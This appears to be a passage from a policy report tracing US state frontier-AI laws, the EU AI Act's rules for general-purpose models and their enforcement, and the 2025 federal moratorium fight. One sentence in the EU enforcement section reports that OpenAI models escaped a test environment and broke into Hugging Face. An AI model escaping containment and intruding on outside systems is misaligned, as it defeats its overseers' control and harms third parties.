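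But Newsom rejected some of the industry's arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did not act. He wanted safety protocols and clear consequences for bad actors.

Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable, and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. The advocacy group Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

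Wiener had the stronger argument about thresholds. A bill that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers, and Newsom could have asked for a wider bill. A year later he signed one with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His objection to acting without enough evidence was more consistent with his later actions, since he appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI and waited for its report. Heavy opposition from an industry important to California presumably mattered too, though the veto message does not show how much.

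### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely kept the requirements for safety plans but dropped the clauses that had drawn most of the opposition. It has no requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no new liability for catastrophes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

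The law places its strictest requirements on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

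SB 53 was much better for open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have been. Meta could release a frontier model under SB 53 as long as it published a framework, followed it, and disclosed its risk assessment. It did not have to control copies of the model or show that other people's changes would be safe.

The expert group that Newsom appointed also made compromise easier. It recommended "trust but verify", which Anthropic (2025) cited when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Anthropic said the bill would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so that competition would not push companies to abandon them. It contrasted this approach with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", a harsher description of SB 1047 than Amodei gave Newsom in August 2024, when he called the required safety plans flexible and noted that companies could decide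 their details.

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline. The main difference is that SB 53 does not impose liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had offered to accept. Wiener therefore gave up more than Anthropic, the large company that supported him most, had asked him to.

OpenAI and Meta lobbied over SB 53 until late in the process. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had made certain federal or European commitments. Both companies accepted the law after Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step. An Andreessen Horowitz lobbyist still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. The final law also omitted the verification part of "trust but verify". According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version had required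 annual independent audits, and bills on chatbots and health care lost similar clauses.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. At that point, the New York bill was stricter than California's. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An Andreessen Horowitz partner attacked the bill. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark thought the bill was too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies.

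New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than in California. From 1 January 2027, the main duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the revised law. Legislators had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

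Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law uses the same definitions and thresholds as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike those laws, it requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can again reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

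An Illinois auditor can see the company's relevant internal records and must report any material departures from the law, including failures to follow the company's own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. But a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework. SB 1047's auditors would have had a harder question to answer, because the bill required companies to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

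The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards or certification, the Springfield Business Journal reported. TechNet's concern about the missing standards was reasonable, though the legislature gave auditors and companies more than a year to prepare.

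### Who checks the auditors

Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 brought independent verification organisations into state law. The idea of using private regulators goes back to at least 2023, when Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would set the goals and license private firms to regulate companies on their behalf. Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom listed private regulators among the ways to give companies an incentive to act safely.

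State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this form of oversight. The bill then called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. Developers could have gained some protection from lawsuits if these bodies certified their models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This protection was the main attraction for companies, and Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance offered developers a similar bargain. Critics could object that a developer might in effect buy legal protection by paying the body that certified its models.

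By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer included the liability shield. It proposed a state commission that would write two levels of standards, one for complying with the law and a higher one for best practice. Verification organisations would check companies against the higher level. The Alliance for Secure AI, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill, which gave it backing from groups concerned with catastrophic risk and groups concerned with children and consumers. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

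On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and its standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as verification organisations. An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the court may consider that the model was audited, but the audit does not settle the case.

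AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors more broadly. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors can sell or carry out covered AI audits in California (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must refuse work if a financial interest would compromise their independence. The Illinois audits will begin a year before California's registry is due.

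Anthropic endorsed both bills, and OpenAI announced its support hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. (Gizmodo also wrongly reported that SB 813 creates the commission, which had been removed from the bill.) Two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It feared that courts would come to expect a supposedly voluntary audit. It also argued that California should decide which uses of AI need independent checks before creating a class of official checkers.

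This order suits opponents of audits. In a letter against an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber, TechNet and other trade associations complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and professional rules. If legislators cannot require audits until there are qualified auditors, and cannot set qualifications until they require audits, neither will happen. Each objection is reasonable by itself, and an auditing regime built too quickly could mislead the public. But Illinois and California have now each started with a different one of these two steps.

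### Did the companies change their minds?

| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Start | Companies for | Companies and trade groups against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Reasonable care, safety plan, shutdown ability, annual audit | Vetoed in September 2024 | Anthropic, with doubts, and Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
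| SB 53, California | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Meta sought changes; trade groups opposed it |
| RAISE Act, New York | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the rewrite | Andreessen Horowitz, before the rewrite |
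| SB 315, Illinois | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an annual outside audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet |
| SB 813, California | Auditors that want official designation | Meet the state's criteria and report annually | January 2027, criteria due by 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Business Software Alliance, TechNet |
| AB 1405, California | Anyone selling covered AI audits | Register and remain independent | Registration required from January 2029 | OpenAI, Anthropic | California Chamber and TechNet, on an earlier version |

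The bills gained most of their new support by becoming weaker. None of the five laws that passed includes SB 1047's shutdown duty, release ban or liability provisions. Much of what remains is already common practice at the largest developers, so the laws require little change from them. The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts nearly all startups, which gave their investors less reason to oppose the bills and makes it hard to argue that the laws protect large companies from small ones.

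By 2026 OpenAI had shifted to supporting state laws while still asking for federal rules. It also came to accept annual audits in Illinois after two larger states had dropped them. This may be partly because, once California and New York had nearly identical laws, a third like them added little work and the industry could offer their shared approach to Congress as a template.

Anthropic's position changed more, and toward stricter rules. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block or reverse a release. In July 2024 his company had wanted the state to stay out of the contents of safety plans. It had more or less announced the change a month later, when it told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

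The trade associations hardly changed their positions. They represent many companies besides frontier developers, including firms that might one day have to pay for audits of ordinary business software.

No state has since passed a law as demanding as SB 1047, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would now accept one. Before its rewrite, the RAISE Act came closest, with a release ban and large fines, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic endorsed that version.

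## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of the American state laws. The Act imposes duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a model off the market. The Commission's original proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and in November 2023 three governments tried to remove the binding rules that had since been added.

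### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend the proposal and then settle a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants.

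Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces how the Act's treatment of general-purpose systems changed during negotiations. In 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article that left these systems outside the Act until someone used one for a purpose the Act covered. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed some duties for systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech Republic, which chaired next, wanted to go further. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", a large model that can do many different tasks, regardless of how it was used.

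Many rights advocates wanted the rules to cover the original developers of general-purpose models. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla led a policy brief against exempting those developers, with 57 further signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Mozilla organised its joint statement in defence of open models the same year. Regulating developers is compatible with defending open models, but American opponents of licensing seldom supported both.

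About 150 European companies objected in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that Parliament's version would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use, and so endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a co-founder of the Paris developer Mistral and its main lobbyist. As a minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that made its rules different from America's.

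### The dispute of November 2023

On 24 October the negotiators seemed to agree on two tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models, most of which were not European. Spain, then chairing the Council, drafted a text that would require all providers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers in the upper tier would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. But at a working meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early.

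In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments proposed an alternative they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Sanctions could come only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

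The governments argued that the risks lay in applications, not in the underlying technology. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had made a similar argument in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it. But a model, unlike C, can write the malware for a user who asks, which weakens the comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that control had to begin with the developer and that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law.

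Small businesses were divided. Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would stop them catching up with American and Chinese rivals. But most small firms use models rather than train them, and a law that covered only applications would give them duties that model developers did not have, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* pointed out. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, therefore wanted foundation models regulated, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). The main German and French industry federations opposed the two tiers.

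Creators' organisations sided with Parliament. The European Writers' Council, which represents 220,000 writers and translators, protested in its *Letter of concern on the stopped negotiations* (2023) that governments were sacrificing authors' rights for a few start-ups. About fifteen other groups, including journalists and songwriters, wanted AI companies to prove they had trained their systems lawfully, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*.

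Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence, thinks lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive. It counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, and reports that Germany took up the company's argument for regulating only applications. Mistral had just 22 employees, yet its representatives dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu, a founder of the start-up Dust who was also at the dinner, wrote that he had said something one week and heard Macron announce a policy based on it the next.

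The companies' access to both governments does not prove influence over them, and both governments already wanted a European competitor to OpenAI. But the law firm Taylor Wessing, which was not campaigning on the rules, also attributes the reversal to pressure from the two companies. After Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, some Green members of Parliament raised the suspicion that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The evidence for this is much weaker, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

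### The compromise

The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November, and negotiators agreed on a version of it in December after a 36-hour session. The Act keeps two tiers, with binding rules for both.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
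| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate smaller models, using criteria such as the number of business users. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemption is only partial, and it does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

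The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California's bills. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated that a training run of that size cost about $10 million, against $100 million for 10²⁶ operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies than it expected, and guessed that Mistral's newest large model already exceeded the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote the same month that only GPT-4 did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with nearly four times the threshold amount, so the model could not use the EU's open-source exemption, although SB 1047 would have exempted it.

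France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but their companies were content with the result. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. The open-source exemption helped Mistral in particular, since it published many of its models. Small firms that build on other companies' models gained a right to information from most developers.

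Parliament kept binding rules and fines but lost most of the duties it had wanted for every model, including checks on fundamental rights. Those checks had mattered to rights groups, but many of them spent the last days of the negotiation on police use of AI, the subject of a letter that 70 organisations sent on 8 December, reproduced in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). Creators won a public summary of training content, but they did not get the proof of lawful training they had asked for, or any payment.

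Safety groups arguably did best, because the Act requires testing and risk reduction for the most powerful models even when their developers publish the weights. Some critics still thought the threshold for these requirements was too high. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal forum, argued that all foundation models should have to undergo adversarial testing and have safeguards against misuse.

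The victory also had a political downside for safety advocates, according to Leicht. They had mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models, but to get them they had to help save a very large bill full of concessions to other civil-society groups. Industry and many right-wing parties disliked those concessions, and safety advocates may find it hard to distance themselves from the concessions.

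The concessions also did not secure the national champions. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 leading start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, which left Mistral as Europe's only plausible rival to OpenAI and Google. The Act is very unlikely to have been the main cause, since its duties on models did not start until August 2025. According to Bertuzzi (2025), Mensch said in March 2025 that the Act had been premature but was "in a workable state", and that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem.

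### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

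Large technology companies pressed the Commission to weaken the draft code of practice, according to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. The United States mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Creators had already written to the Commission in 2024 to ask for "meaningful implementation" of the Act. The signatories included the European Federation of Journalists and several composers' and producers' associations (Euronews, 2024).

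The final code of 10 July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that month that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. As the largest Western publisher of open weights, Meta would also have found it harder than closed developers to monitor its models after release. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. This position was consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, which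 had no copyright provisions.

### The campaign for delay

As the experts finished the code, European companies campaigned to postpone the Act itself. Start-ups including Synthesia and Lovable published an open letter asking for a pause. A few days later, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 companies organised by the American investment firm General Catalyst, published another. According to BeBeez, the second letter's signatories included the founders of Mistral and of the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy.

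The Commission did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The companies had more success with the rules for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

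During the negotiations, German chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted looser rules for industrial AI because other laws already covered many of the products, and Siemens complained of "double regulation". Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, replied that moving these products out of the Act would create twelve separate compliance systems, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

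In 2023, Germany and France proposed that Europe regulate uses of AI and leave models to a code of conduct. The outcome is nearly the reverse, since the rules on models now apply and most of the rules on high-risk uses do not. One likely reason is that the model rules burden a few developers, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers across the economy, which together have far more political influence than Mistral.

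### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw it, but companies do not need a licence to release a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

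Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

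The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48 instead says the 30 companies' replies were about safety and security. The recipients include Chinese companies, but the Commission has not named them. It was still reviewing the replies in October. The requests reveal little about whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model, because they are not findings that a company broke the law.

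The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on other firms' models, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With so few staff, the office will probably depend heavily on these reports.

### How the European alignment differs from the American one

Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed the upper tier, although it applied mostly to their American rivals and Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would predict that European developers favoured it. The most likely explanation is that they hoped to train models large enough to fall under it, and Clark's guess suggests that Mistral soon did. Their governments treated them as national champions, companies whose success counts as a public interest. American developers also appeal to the national interest when they warn about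 losing to China, but they are defending a lead, and several are big enough to afford to comply with the rules they oppose.

Copyright holders also mattered much more in Europe. A 2019 EU directive lets companies mine published works for data unless the owner has opted out, and an owner can hardly enforce an opt-out without knowing what a developer used. Writers and musicians therefore had a strong interest in disclosure rules for models, and they became allies of safety researchers, with whom they otherwise had little in common. The nearest American parallel is SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047, but that bill offered performers nothing on training data.

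Free-speech objections, which are central to many American disputes, hardly featured in the European fight over foundation models. Opponents mostly complained about competitiveness, unclear definitions and trade secrets. European law gives governments more room than the First Amendment does to restrict expression for a legitimate purpose, so a constitutional challenge would have been a weaker threat. This may also have made rules about content easier to pass. CSIS notes that the European regime treats large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as risks for developers to manage, while the American state laws cover only physical and economic catastrophes. Since August 2026 the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on how to do it.

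## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European Union's AI Act, so most American rules on AI come from the states. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress, with support from the White House and large developers, tried twice to stop states from making or enforcing such rules. The Senate rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to 1, and negotiators dropped the second. President Trump then tried to get much of the same effect through an executive order.

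### A ten-year ban

The R Street Institute proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending package, alongside $500 million for modernising federal computer systems. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

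Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the moratorium's full text. The text defines automated decision systems to include any process based on statistics or data analysis whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, so a lender's credit-scoring formula could have counted as well as a chatbot. It made exceptions for criminal penalties and for laws mainly meant to make AI easier to adopt. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interprets the text as also exempting general laws that apply to AI and other products alike. The moratorium would have covered the frontier safety bills that California and New York were then considering.

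The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican who had voted for it, said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would vote against the package if it came back with the moratorium still in it.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His text of 5 June would have withheld broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. The main subsidy programme, BEAD, had $42 billion, and some Republicans objected to putting their states' grants at risk.

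On 25 June Cruz relabelled the moratorium a voluntary "temporary pause" and said that it affected only $500 million of new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe him and thought the Commerce Secretary could still use the clause to withhold the rest of the BEAD funding. The amount at risk mattered because a rich state could have ignored the condition if it stood to lose only a share of $500 million.

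### The compromise and its collapse

Cruz also had to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people using AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. On 21 May, the day before the House vote, the country singer Martina McBride and the head of the Recording Industry Association of America testified about deepfakes before the subcommittee that Blackburn chaired. Two days later the Human Artistry Campaign sent Senate leaders its *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) on behalf of an alliance of more than 180 creative organisations.

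Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz on 29 June. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and people's names, voices and likenesses. To qualify for an exemption, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That condition probably made the exemptions useless to those who had asked for them. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Child-safety laws written for chatbots had the same problem. Without the condition, though, states might have kept many laws that companies disliked by presenting them as child protection, so it was hard to write an exemption that satisfied both senators.

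Opponents had about a day to explain this. More than 130 organisations signed a letter arguing that laws written in response to AI burden it by design. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statement with others. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the new text without its input. Cantwell warned that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on were not too burdensome. The week before, Congress had received a letter from a group of bereaved parents, including Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

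Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis spent Monday attacking the deal on Bannon's programme *War Room*. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He asked Trump's aides to keep the president quiet. Cruz said Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement that night.

Blackburn withdrew on Monday evening and filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz voted for it too, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

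Participants disagree about who changed Blackburn's mind. Nguyen's Republican sources credited Bannon and Davis, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, although his organisation had also opposed the moratorium. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. According to IAPP, the letter from the 130 organisations apparently prompted her reversal. Both accounts may be partly right. Musicians and children's advocates had made her vote conditional on these exemptions, and their allies then showed that she had not really obtained them. Bannon and Davis made it safer for other Republicans to follow her.

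The final vote made opposition to the moratorium look broader than it was. According to Nguyen, the Senate was split 50 to 50 until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, joined the amendment, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Most Republicans changed sides only after it was clear they would lose. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also does not think almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. It blames the defeat on the way Cruz had to write the provision for reconciliation.

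### The arguments over a national rule

Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. They mainly argued that different state laws would form a "patchwork" too costly to follow, especially for startups. Sam Altman told Cruz in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. *Reason* magazine counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed.

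Free-market groups added a constitutional argument. Because data crosses state borders, the Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* treats virtually all economic activity involving AI as interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. It also argues that laws on matters like discrimination already apply to AI. Nicastro (2025) wrote in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* that federalism works best when the effects of a state's policy experiments stay within that state. Vice President JD Vance had the more partisan goal of keeping "progressive" states from controlling the technology.

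Opponents replied that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Some, writing in AI Frontiers, called the moratorium a prohibition, as distinct from ordinary preemption, which normally substitutes a federal rule. They knew of no case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. There are precedents for a ban without a federal replacement. In 1978, Congress deregulated airline fares and routes and barred states from regulating them. But that law covered a few matters in one industry, while the moratorium would have covered almost any use of AI.

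Nicastro's argument is strongest for rules on developers, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate one for California. It is much weaker for a state law against using AI to imitate a singer or screen job applicants. The House text treated both kinds of law alike. The patchwork argument has also lost some force, because California, New York and Illinois later passed frontier laws with the same definitions and thresholds.

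Some free-market advocates opposed the moratorium. Pye (2025), the founder of a libertarian policy organization, wrote in *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were working on its own framework. Since it was not, he thought only states could check the industry. Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican, also opposed the moratorium.

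State officials of both parties defended their powers. Cantwell counted 40 attorneys general against the moratorium, and 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators signed a joint letter opposing it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. The AFL-CIO and the dockworkers' union wanted to keep state protections against automation. Public Citizen worried about health care, housing and policing. Safety groups feared losing the only frontier rules likely to pass soon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the moratorium would undermine rules on robocalls and self-driving cars.

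### The second attempt and the executive order

In late 2025 the White House, technology companies and Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump, whose silence may have decided the July vote, openly supported the idea this time and threatened to sue states that regulated AI. But an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democratic senator Brian Schatz called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Negotiators removed it in early December, as Jones reported in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*.

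He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows an order that works indirectly:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with no other job than challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to BEAD money left over for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
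- Other agencies had to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what models produce.

The instruction to the FTC relies on an unusual legal theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under this theory, a state that required a developer to alter a model's truthful output would be requiring deception, so federal law would override the requirement. The order cited Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and said it might force models to give false results. The theory is strongest for factual answers. It is much harder to argue that adjusting a prediction, such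 as a score that ranks job applicants, makes it false.

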